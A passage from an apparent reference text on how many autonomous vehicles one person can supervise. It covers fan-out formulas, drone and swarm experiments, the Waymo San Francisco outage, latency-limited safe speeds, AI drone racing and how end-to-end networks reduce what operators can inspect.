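Adding information can also make a display harder to use. After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticized the manufacturer and the ministry for giving crews "a disproportionate level of complexity," according to Janes. The landing system alone had more than a dozen specific causes for an abort, many with their own override. The 2016 inquiry noted that two of those overrides were swapped, so each did what the other was named for.

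The WK006 crew could have been usefully warned in one short sentence that the computer had registered a landing while the drone was 99 meters up. A crew who saw both facts together would have had 57 seconds before the nose went down. Master Override did not disable the manual abort button, and according to the Defence Safety Authority, aborting the landing for any reason makes the computer register the drone as airborne again.

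## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The Watchkeeper crews supervised one drone at a time. Many companies and armed forces instead want one person to supervise several vehicles, partly because it would cost less. How many vehicles one person can manage depends mostly on how often each one needs help and how long that help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose the farmer buys more survey drones. Each one flies for five minutes before it needs a decision, such as whether to refly a blurred strip, and the farmer takes thirty seconds to deal with it. The five minutes are the drone's neglect time (NT), the time it performs acceptably without human attention. The thirty seconds are the interaction time (IT), the time the farmer has to attend to the drone before leaving it alone again.

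While one drone flies by itself for NT seconds, the farmer has time to help NT/IT others. Adding the first drone gives the fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can supervise:

FO = NT / IT + 1

For the farmer, the formula gives 300/30 + 1, or 11 drones. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it for ground robots, but nothing in it is specific to the ground. If a drone needs constant steering, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one. Either doubling the neglect time to ten minutes or halving the interaction time to fifteen seconds raises the fan-out to 21.

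Neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A farmer who doesn't mind a few holes in the map can leave the drones alone for longer than one who needs a complete map.

A drone may also need help in more than one loop. In the example, each drone takes 30 of every 330 seconds, or 9 percent of the farmer's time. If the drones could not plan their own routes, and each needed ten seconds of directions after every fifty seconds of flight, navigation would take another 17 percent. At 26 percent per drone, the farmer could supervise only three. Automating the navigation loop would bring the number back to 11, even though the farmer would be no faster at judging blurred strips.

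With 11 drones, however, the farmer would be busy every second of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the farmer could supervise seven drones.

### Waiting for help

The basic formula works only if the drones ask for help one after another, each just as the farmer becomes free. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or the farmer may not notice that a drone has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

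FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The waiting time WT is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator helps another, plus the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realize that it needs help. WT doesn't include the time a vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong with it and enters a command, because that is already part of the interaction time.

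If each drone waits an average of 60 seconds for the farmer's attention, the fan-out falls from 11 to 300/90 + 1, or about 4.

A wait of 60 seconds may sound long for someone who pays attention, but queues alone could cause it. Suppose that each drone asks for help at random moments, after 300 seconds on average, and that the farmer notices every request immediately. The help takes 30 seconds on average, but sometimes much more or less. Standard queueing theory (with exponentially distributed times) then gives these results:

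| Drones | Share of time the farmer is busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out calculated with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 10 s | 8.6 |
| 7 | 59% | 25 s | 6.4 |
| 11 | 84% | 64 s | 4.2 |

The last column shows that the formula's result depends on how many drones the farmer had when the waits were measured, which is a problem. With four drones, the waits are short, and the formula suggests the farmer could take on four more. With 11, the waits are long, and it suggests the farmer has far too many. The calculated fan-out matches the number of drones somewhere between six and seven.

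Adding the two waits together is also questionable, because it counts some of the farmer's time twice. When the farmer fails to notice a drone, both the farmer's time and the drone's are lost, but when a drone waits in a queue, the farmer is busy helping another one. The double counting puts the formula's estimates on the low side. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit and did not mean it as an exact prediction.

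### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having twelve people each supervise four simulated combat drones that were attacking air defenses. Nine of the twelve were military officers or officer trainees. The drones flew themselves along prepared routes. The participants steered them around new threats, kept them on schedule and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire weapons. They also answered questions from a simulated superior. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen.

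The participants had one of four displays to help them manage the schedule:

- a table of times
- a colored timeline with the same information
- the timeline, with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds (management by exception)

Lost situation awareness caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. The researchers recorded a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing. They tracked people's actions through mouse clicks and computer records, so some of this time may have been silent thinking.

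Adding queues and lost awareness to the formula reduced fan-out in the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The waits reduced fan-out by 36 percent even under management by exception, where the computer did the arming and firing, which should have removed most of the waiting. Waits remained because participants still had to notice when a route or schedule needed changing.

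The display with suggestions did surprisingly badly. In the busier session, participants who used it had queues as long as those of participants with the plain table, and the researchers concluded that the group with suggestions was not effectively controlling even its four drones. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that these participants fixated on perfecting the schedule. They could ask for permission to delay a strike, and the computer suggested delays that would prevent a busy period. But each suggestion solved one conflict without regard to the rest of the plan, so accepting it could create another. The participants neglected drones that needed help immediately while they worked on problems that might occur in ten minutes.

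Only three people used each display, which is too few to rank the displays with confidence. The finding that most waiting came from lost awareness is more convincing, because it held in both the quiet sessions (63 percent) and the busy ones (72 percent). Faster software for entering commands would do little to reduce this waiting.

### Testing the formulas

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether either formula could predict the best number of vehicles. Twelve participants used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. The participants chose where the robots should go, and the robots found their own way there. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes,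 participants lost every robot still in the maze.

Participants collected more objects with six robots than with two or four, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots when they had six or eight, often because they misjudged how long it would take to get a robot out. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the teams grew.

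The basic formula gave a different answer for each team size. With two robots, people had time to spare and kept changing the robots' routes. Each change ended a period of neglect early, so the measured neglect time was short and the calculated fan-out was low. With eight robots, the same people left each one alone until it reached its goal. The formula gave a result between four and six only when the measurements came from the larger teams. A company that tests a new control station with two drones could therefore underestimate how many each operator can handle.

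When Crandall and Cummings included waiting times, the formula's estimates were more consistent but lower than the number of robots people had managed. The formula is supposed to give an upper limit, so these estimates were too low, possibly because time spent in queues was counted twice. Two other methods did no better overall, and none of the four consistently predicted the best team size. The formulas are still useful for comparing designs, for example to find out whether a longer neglect time or a shorter interaction would help more.

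### Nine early results

In 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* listed the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of nine simulation results. Three came from the two-drone experiment by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues, and two from the experiments by Ruff's and Dunlap's teams on approving a drone's plans. The others concerned combat drones, flying munitions that search for their own targets, Tomahawk cruise missiles and air traffic control.

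The table uses the six steps of automation from the beginning of this reference, which run from no help (I) to a computer that acts alone (VI). Step IV is management by consent and step V is management by exception. The table leaves out motion control, which was fully automatic in every case.

| What one person controlled | Navigation | Mission | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon's drones, basic setup | I | I | 1 |
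| Dixon's drones, with autopilot | IV | I | 2 |
| Dixon's drones, with sound alerts | I | IV | 2 |
| Ruff's drones | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Dunlap's combat drones | IV | IV | 4 |
| Other combat drones | IV | III–IV | 5 |
| Searching munitions | VI | IV–V | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | V | – | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | VI | IV | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues saw two groups in these numbers. People could control four or five vehicles with management by consent in the mission loop and some help in navigation. They could control eight to twelve only with management by exception in one of the two loops.

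The second part of this explanation does not quite fit the table. The Tomahawk operators had the most vehicles of all, but the missiles' mission loop used management by consent, and their navigation was fully automatic. The three highest numbers have something else in common, which is that the computer could handle navigation without waiting for anyone's approval. This suggests that the number of vehicles rises mainly when people no longer have to take part in the navigation loop. (Ruff's drones sometimes had this much automation too, but Ruff's team tested no more than four.)

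The vehicles also did different jobs. A missile flies one way and has little time or fuel for changes of plan, so its operator has less to do than the operator of a drone that searches an area and returns. The eight munitions divided the work among themselves, which real munitions could not yet do in 2007. The aircraft in the air traffic study were manned, and the controller had no mission to manage.

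The nine results come from early research and should not guide anyone planning a control room today. All of them came from simulations, and the reviewers estimated the steps of automation afterward. The studies also had no common measure of performance. In most of them, experts judged whether the operator was doing acceptably. The table lists the "very qualified 'yes'" that Dixon's team gave for two drones as a 2, without the qualification. Some studies might have reached higher numbers if they had tested more vehicles.

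One of the nine shows how much the limit depends on what is measured. For the "other combat drones," Cummings and colleagues calculated the cost of a mission, including fuel, missed targets and delays caused by slow decisions. The cost was lowest with two to four drones and rose considerably beyond about five. The 5 in the table is therefore roughly where performance began to collapse, and the lowest cost came with fewer drones.

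When the automation made more mistakes, operators in Ruff's experiments trusted it less and performed worse, especially when they supervised more drones. This makes sense in terms of fan-out, because an operator who has to check a computer's work needs more time for each interaction.

### Fifteen drones in a mixed-reality headset

An experiment shows how people change the way they work as the number of drones grows. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city center. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the buildings with the drones flying around them. The drones chose their own routes and avoided collisions, while the pilots dealt with problems such as a drone losing its satellite position. Pilots could reroute drones, or fly one at a time by hand while the others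 continued automatically.

The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. A perfect score was 1. The workload ratings came from the pilots themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
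| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of individual drones fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, while their awareness of the mission changed little. So they kept up with the mission loop but lost track of the health monitoring loop.

The fall in the last row is partly due to the design of the experiment. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, and 15 drones covering 39.6 points each would have needed 594. Some of the drones probably had too little left to inspect, so the figures don't show that the pilots were slowing them down.

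With five drones, the pilots often intervened to improve the plan. With 15, several pilots responded only to alerts. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of the drones' spacing, the finished surfaces, the warning sounds and the batteries. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights, and one said, "15 I only do in a simulator." Two amateurs preferred 15 because it covered the most ground.

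Xu and colleagues conclude that one pilot can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. This estimate is rough because the study had only six pilots and didn't compare the display with any other. The results also don't establish whether a pilot needs to be aware of every drone. If the software reliably reports each problem, a pilot who can't remember which drone is low on charge may still respond in time.

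### One commander and a swarm

The US military research agency DARPA went much further in its OFFSET program, in which teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!", based on one team's work in the program's final field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

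A single commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander usually chose a tactic and a place, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could automatically take over its task. The team also prepared mission plans that let the commander send out dozens of vehicles with a few signals.

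The vehicles had to find and read printed tags that stood for people, bombs and information. Some tags could also disable a vehicle by radio. A disabled drone flew home, and a disabled ground robot drove to a "medic," where it could return to service.

The researchers' software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and the noise in the room. Estimates ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more meant overload. Across twelve shifts and two commanders, about 3 percent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range.

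Some periods were more difficult than the average. On November 16, the commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched, and 16 percent of the estimates from that period showed overload. The longest overload in any shift lasted just over four minutes. It happened because the commander was trying to give orders through a failing radio network, not because of the number of drones.

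The evidence for 100 robots has several limits:

- On November 16, the commander used 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but the team had only 91 physical ones ready, so at least 12 were simulated. Not all of them were active at the same time.
- The next day, a commander did have more than 100 vehicles at work at once, but all of them were simulated. Simulated vehicles always carried out their orders and never blocked one another.
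- The team once placed 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work that day.
- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week.
- The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual part of the workload from an existing model of a different task. For a job that consists largely of looking at a display, this is a serious gap.

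Also, the "one person" is only the commander. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground and told the commander which tactics to use.

Even with these limits, the exercise involved far more vehicles than the 1 to 12 of the early studies. The results are compatible because the commander directed groups of vehicles rather than individual ones. Suppose a group of ten drones can survey a building for 300 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of the commander's attention. The fan-out is still 11, but it now means 11 groups, or 110 drones. This works only if the drones solve most of their problems themselves. If each drone needed its own 30 seconds of help every 300 seconds, the commander could supervise only 11 drones.

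The commander therefore worked almost entirely in the mission loop and left navigation, mapping and flight to the vehicles. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

The advantage disappeared when the commanders had to do more than that. On some shifts, the software could assign either physical or simulated drones to a task. A mistake could have launched a physical drone near people working in the launch area, so one commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one, and reported feeling "red lined." A commander said that without automatic assignment they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything else. Steering a ground robot to within two feet of a tag was also slow, because the commander had to allow for errors in the robot's estimated position and guess how its route planner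 would behave.

The exercise also showed how one cause can affect many vehicles at once. On November 17, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one older model began falling soon after launch. The team suspected that the wind had tilted them past their limit and that they had then stopped correcting. The commander's display was not receiving position data when this began, but once it was, the commander tried to recall all the drones of that model. A commander who works only in the mission loop can recall drones whose flight loops are failing, but can't keep them in the air.

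### When many vehicles need help together

Robotaxis are the largest everyday example of a few people helping many vehicles. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant (Waymo, 2026). The ratio is approximate because not every car is on the road at once and the 70 include a team that responds to collisions and other emergencies.

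Waymo says these assistants advise the car's software and do not directly control the vehicle, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. The car controls its own steering, speed and braking, so it can stand still while it waits for advice, which a drone in the air cannot do.

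At a ratio of 43 cars to one assistant, the assistant responds when a car requests help, rather than watching all 43. If each response takes one minute, the fan-out formula gives 43 when a car needs help after every 42 minutes of driving. Waymo's actual figures may be quite different, but any such ratio depends on requests being rare and spread out.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion.

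An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one assistant has 43 cars, each car sends a question after two hours of driving, and each answer takes a minute. The assistant is busy about a third of the time, and most cars get an answer almost immediately. If the lights then go out and each car sends a question after every 20 minutes of driving, the assistant at first receives more than two questions a minute and can answer only one. The queue grows until the cars still driving send only one question a minute. At that point, 20 cars are driving and 23 are waiting, and each car waits about 22 minutes for an answer.

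No car in this example has a fault, and each could have crossed the intersection after a one-minute conversation. The fan-out drops from 121 to 21 because the neglect time shortened for all the cars at once. An average from ordinary days would not predict this drop.

A summary of a public hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), lists more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park.

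Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. The fan-out formulas leave out this dependence because they are meant for vehicles that work independently. In a traffic jam, one late answer can stop several cars, and each may then need help.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure." This seems right for the individual cars, since asking for help when unsure is usually a sensible rule. But the rule must not produce more requests than the available assistants can handle, and on that day it did. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings,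 who co-wrote the formula for waiting times, took the outage as a sign that remote assistance needs regulation.

A company could prepare for such a surge by employing more assistants. In the example, the assistant's 43 cars would need more than twice as many assistants during a power cut, and most of those assistants would have little to do on other days. Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars send confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and said after the outage that it was adapting them to its current scale. Its cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively." The company also told the hearing that it had created a system to handle the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, but its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to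 cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

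## What faster AI processing changes

Faster AI processing makes little difference to the loops that keep a drone upright, which were already automatic and too fast for people.

Faster AI processing changes the mapping, navigation and mission loops. People used to study the footage, read the map and choose the route at their own pace, while the vehicle waited or flew slowly. Software can now do much of this in a fraction of a second, so vehicles can fly faster and make more decisions per minute than a person can check. Some designers have also merged several loops into one neural network, which leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect.

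### Latency and speed

A vehicle that can't steer around an obstacle has to stop before reaching it. Let v be its speed, R its sensing range, b its braking deceleration, and L the latency between the moment an obstacle comes into range and the moment the vehicle starts to brake. The vehicle is safe only if

v · L + v² / (2b) ≤ R

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same reasoning. It requires that a vehicle can stop within the distance at which its sensors are guaranteed to detect an obstacle, minus the distance it travels while computing.

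For a drone with a sensing range of 10 meters and a braking deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the condition gives these limits:

| Latency | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 6.2 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s |
| 0.01 s | 9.95 m/s |
| None | 10 m/s |

Suppose that software brakes after a tenth of a second, while a person watching the camera feed needs a second to see the obstacle, decide and press a button. With the software handling the braking, the drone can fly at 9.5 meters per second. If the software misses an obstacle at that speed, the drone travels 9.5 of the 10 meters to it before the person presses the button. The drone needs another nine meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost full speed.

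The person could still act as a backup if the drone flew at 6.2 meters per second. The higher speed removes this backup. The owner chooses the speed, but an owner who has paid for fast software will usually want to use it.

The table also shows diminishing returns. Cutting the latency from 1 second to 0.1 raises the limit by 3.3 meters per second, but cutting it further to 0.01 adds less than half a meter per second. At a latency of 0.1 seconds, doubling the sensor's range from 10 meters to 20 would raise the limit to 13.7 meters per second.

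A drone that dodges obstacles is subject to a similar limit. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) adds the latency to the time the drone needs to move aside, which gives

v = R / (L + 2√(s/a))

Here s is how far the drone has to move sideways and a is its sideways acceleration. The paper assumes a latency of 15 milliseconds. If a drone sees an obstacle two meters away and has to move 40 centimeters sideways, accelerating at 10 meters per second squared, the dodge takes 0.4 seconds and the speed limit is 4.8 meters per second. With no latency, the limit would be 5.0. The paper concludes that the maneuver matters more than the latency at such short ranges.

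*EdgeFlowNet* (2024) reports a much larger gain. With a sensing range of 3.5 meters, faster image processing raised the theoretical safe speed from about 9 to about 16 meters per second, even though the faster software was less accurate. The calculation allows for several attempts to detect an obstacle reliably, so the delay in processing each image counts several times. Faster processing helps most where processing causes most of the delay. The camera also adds delay, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) counts the time between frames as a separate latency. At 30 frames a second, that is 33 milliseconds, however fast the processor is.

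### Drone racing

In drone racing, quadcopters fly through a series of gates at speeds where a tenth of a second matters. Human pilots wear a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, and they use sticks to set the drone's thrust and rotation rate.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions using only its own sensors and computer. Swift estimated its position from a camera, inertial sensors and a map of the gates. A neural network turned this estimate into the same two commands a pilot gives. The researchers trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results instead of showing it what to do.

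Swift, an AI system that flies racing drones, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, each of whom had practiced on the track for a week. It responded to sensor data in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220. At 22 meters per second, roughly the top speed on that track, a drone covers 0.9 meters in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 meters in 220.

Swift and the pilots differed in more than latency. Swift had inertial sensors, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had better cameras, which captured 120 frames a second to Swift's 30. Swift also took tighter turns, possibly because it planned further ahead. The races therefore don't show how much of Swift's success came from reacting faster.

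In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human champions in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first such win in an international competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains that the drone had one forward-facing camera, which took 90 pictures a second, and a small neural network that sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. In simulations, the researchers assumed that each picture arrived 17 milliseconds late. The drone reached 28 meters per second.

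The drone was clearly faster than the human pilots. It completed the two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while the fastest human time in the published results is 19.14. But it never had to beat a champion who completed the course. None of its three human opponents has a finishing time for the race against it, and neither drone finished the final.

A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026. *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (Bernama, 2026) reports that an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. In the best-of-nine final, the drone and Kim had four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) quotes a TII researcher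 who said that Kim had also fallen during the contest but was able to fly on. She added that unfamiliar lighting and the disturbance from nearby drones could make an autonomous drone lose control. In a separate race, only one of four autonomous drones completed the track.

The AI Grand Prix, another competition in 2026, was less predictable because the teams did not know exactly where the gates would be. In the semi-final, a Kazakh team's drone flew into the frame of the first gate at full speed. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time, flew through it carefully and then searched for the next. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that a founder of the Czech team compared the drone to a robot vacuum cleaner. The team came ninth of fifteen and advanced to the final.

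Drone races leave out most of what an operator does. The organizers set the goal, and in Abu Dhabi the drone had a map of the gates, so it had no mission decisions to make and nothing to explore. It could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in a race against three of them. A racing team can also accept crashes that would be intolerable over a street. The network the Delft team used to win the 2025 time trial finished five of its seven flights (71 percent), while a slower network finished 88 percent of its 43 flights.

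A race between a human pilot and a computer doesn't test supervision, because both do the same job. If a supervisor needed one second to stop the Delft drone at top speed, the drone would travel 28 meters in that time, in a hall 100 meters long.

### One network instead of several loops

Swift still used an ordinary rotation-rate loop to carry out its network's commands, but the Delft drone has no such loop. Its network converts the drone's estimated position, speed and tilt into four motor commands, so a single calculation both determines the path to the next gate and keeps the drone stable.

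Engineers merge loops partly because ordinary inner loops become hard to predict when the motors are close to their limits, as a racing drone's often are. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a single network needs simpler computation than steps such as combining maps. Errors and delays can also build up along a chain of separate programs.

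Some networks replace the mapping loop as well. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) first reduces each camera picture to an outline of the gates. A second network turns the outlines, rotation rates and rotor speeds into motor commands 90 times a second. The system flew a real drone at up to 21 meters per second. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) describes a drone that receives a picture of a place and flies to where it was taken, even in surroundings the drone has never seen. Its network uses the camera pictures and its own last commands, with no map and no explicit estimate of the drone's position.

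Other designers keep one step open to inspection. The network in *Stereo-Planner* (2026) turns images from two cameras into a planned path, which other software then flies. A program could check whether the path enters a no-fly zone before the drone follows it. However, the network doesn't produce a map of distances, so there is no direct way to check which obstacles it detected.

These designs differ in what a person or a monitoring program can inspect:

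| System | What the network produces | What else can be inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade, such as PX4's | No network needed | Estimated position, and the target speed, tilt and rotation rate |
| Swift | Thrust and rotation rate | Estimated position |
| Delft's 2025 drone | Motor commands | Gates found in the picture, estimated position |
| SkyDreamer | Motor commands | Gate outlines, and a position and speed decoded from the network |
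| Image-goal drone | Low-level control commands | Camera pictures |

Merging the innermost loops into the network matters mainly to engineers, because no operator was watching the target rotation rate anyway. Merging the map matters more to operators because, for example, they can no longer notice drift by seeing doubled walls on it.

Merging also makes it harder to tell which loop a human is in. When a single network handles both navigation and flight, there may be no separate part to identify as faulty, and no setpoint between the two that a pilot can change with the stick. The operator can give the network a new goal, stop it or switch to a different controller. Switching would still work for the mine drone that lost its position near a wall if the drone carried an ordinary tilt controller as a backup.

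Verraest and colleagues tried to recover some of the information that merging hides. They write that earlier networks of this kind "largely operate as black boxes." They also trained their network to estimate the drone's position, speed and other quantities, so engineers can read those estimates during a flight. In one real flight, the estimate was slightly off and the software did not register that the drone had passed a gate. The team could see why, and moved the threshold for registering a pass by 15 centimeters.

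Decoding the position makes the network easier to debug, but the motor commands come from the network's internal state, which may contain information that the decoded values don't show. A correct position on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the next command will be good.

### More decisions than one person can review

Speed also matters when the vehicle isn't about to hit anything. Suppose a group of drones proposes 30 actions a minute, and a person needs six seconds to review each one. Each minute's proposals take 180 seconds to review, so one person can review only ten of them. Reviewing them all would take three people working without pause, or five if each should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. One person reviewing all 30 would have two seconds for each.

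If faster software doubles the number of proposals and the reviewer works at the same speed, the share the reviewer can check falls from a third to a sixth. Slow analysis used to prevent this, because when an analyst needed hours to find one target in drone footage, a commander had plenty of time to consider it before the next one arrived.

In the war in Ukraine, AI has removed much of the delay in reviewing footage. Michael Raska of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in January 2025 that AI processes in seconds footage that might take human operators hours. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes a Ukrainian system called Avengers that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. The system doesn't fire weapons, and people still confirm the targets, but the article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" its recommendations.

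Whether 12,000 reviews a week is too many depends on how long a proper review takes. At six seconds each, they would take 20 hours, or half of one person's working week. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full-time. The article doesn't give the review time or the number of reviewers, so the figure alone can't show that human review has failed. Detections also come in bursts, so a reviewer has far too many in some hours, which a weekly average doesn't show.

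In air defense, attacks can come too fast for a person to approve each interception. The same article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that brings down attacking drones without waiting for individual approval. During a mass attack, waiting could lead to deaths on the ground.

For attack drones, a broken radio link is often the more immediate problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes that jamming near the front routinely cuts the operator's link. Onboard software then completes the attack. The operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of meters before impact. A drone flying at 20 meters per second, for example, would take 15 seconds to cover the last 300 meters, and the operator couldn't call off the attack in that time if someone else came near the target.

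Carey concludes that the requirement for a human to approve every attack is "effectively dead." The Cipher Brief writes that full autonomy is still rare and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. Much of this disagreement arises because they mean different loops. In the attacks Carey describes, a person is still in the loop for choosing the target but not for the last part of the flight. Carey also mentions operators who receive more targets than they can meaningfully review, which is a more serious challenge to human control, but he gives no figures for how common this is.

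Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator whether the onboard AI is fast or slow. Faster processing can let the drone continue its attack without the link, where an older drone might have missed or crashed. Some drones instead trail a fiber-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, so the operator can stay in control all the way to the target.

### How AI can help the operator keep up

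Software that works faster than an operator can also reduce the operator's workload. If a vehicle solves more of its own problems, its neglect time (how long it can operate well without human attention) grows, and one person can supervise more vehicles.

The farmer's drones each fly for 300 seconds before needing 30 seconds of help, which gives a fan-out of 11. If new software decides nine out of ten blurred strips by itself, each drone flies for 3,000 seconds between requests, and the fan-out rises to 101. But the remaining questions are probably the hardest ones. If each takes two minutes, the fan-out is 26, still more than twice the original.

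The farmer no longer sees the other nine decisions. That hardly matters for blurred strips, because a bad one will show up on the finished map and the farmer can fly again. It would matter for the rescue team's drone, which might mistake smoke in a doorway for a wall without alerting anyone. A longer neglect time helps when the vehicle can detect the cases it can't handle, or when people can find and repair its mistakes later. Otherwise someone has to check the decisions the vehicle made on its own, which takes up much of the time saved.

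AI can also sort the questions that reach a person. The Cipher Brief recommends merging duplicate alerts, limiting how many priority alerts one person receives, and showing how confident the system is in each. Merging duplicates can help a lot at little risk. If five drones report each truck, the 30 proposals a minute become six, and the reviewer needs only 36 seconds to check them.

A limit on alerts is riskier, because it hides real cases. Suppose a filter passes on nine of the 30 proposals that arrive each minute and dismisses the other 21, and one in a hundred dismissals is wrong. The reviewer has time each minute for the nine and one randomly chosen dismissal. On average, the reviewer will need 100 minutes to find a wrong dismissal, and by then the filter will have made 21 of them. Such checks can reveal that a filter is getting worse, but they can't catch most individual mistakes.

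Checking the human reviewers is also difficult. The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. Such rates could mean that reviewers approve proposals without looking at them, or that the system is nearly always right. An organization could tell the difference by inserting some proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many reviewers reject.

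Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes a less obvious problem with aids for operators. When operators make mistakes while testing a weapon system, its developers often change the display. She imagines software that identifies targets better than people do. Its testers distrust it whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then correctly agree with the software.

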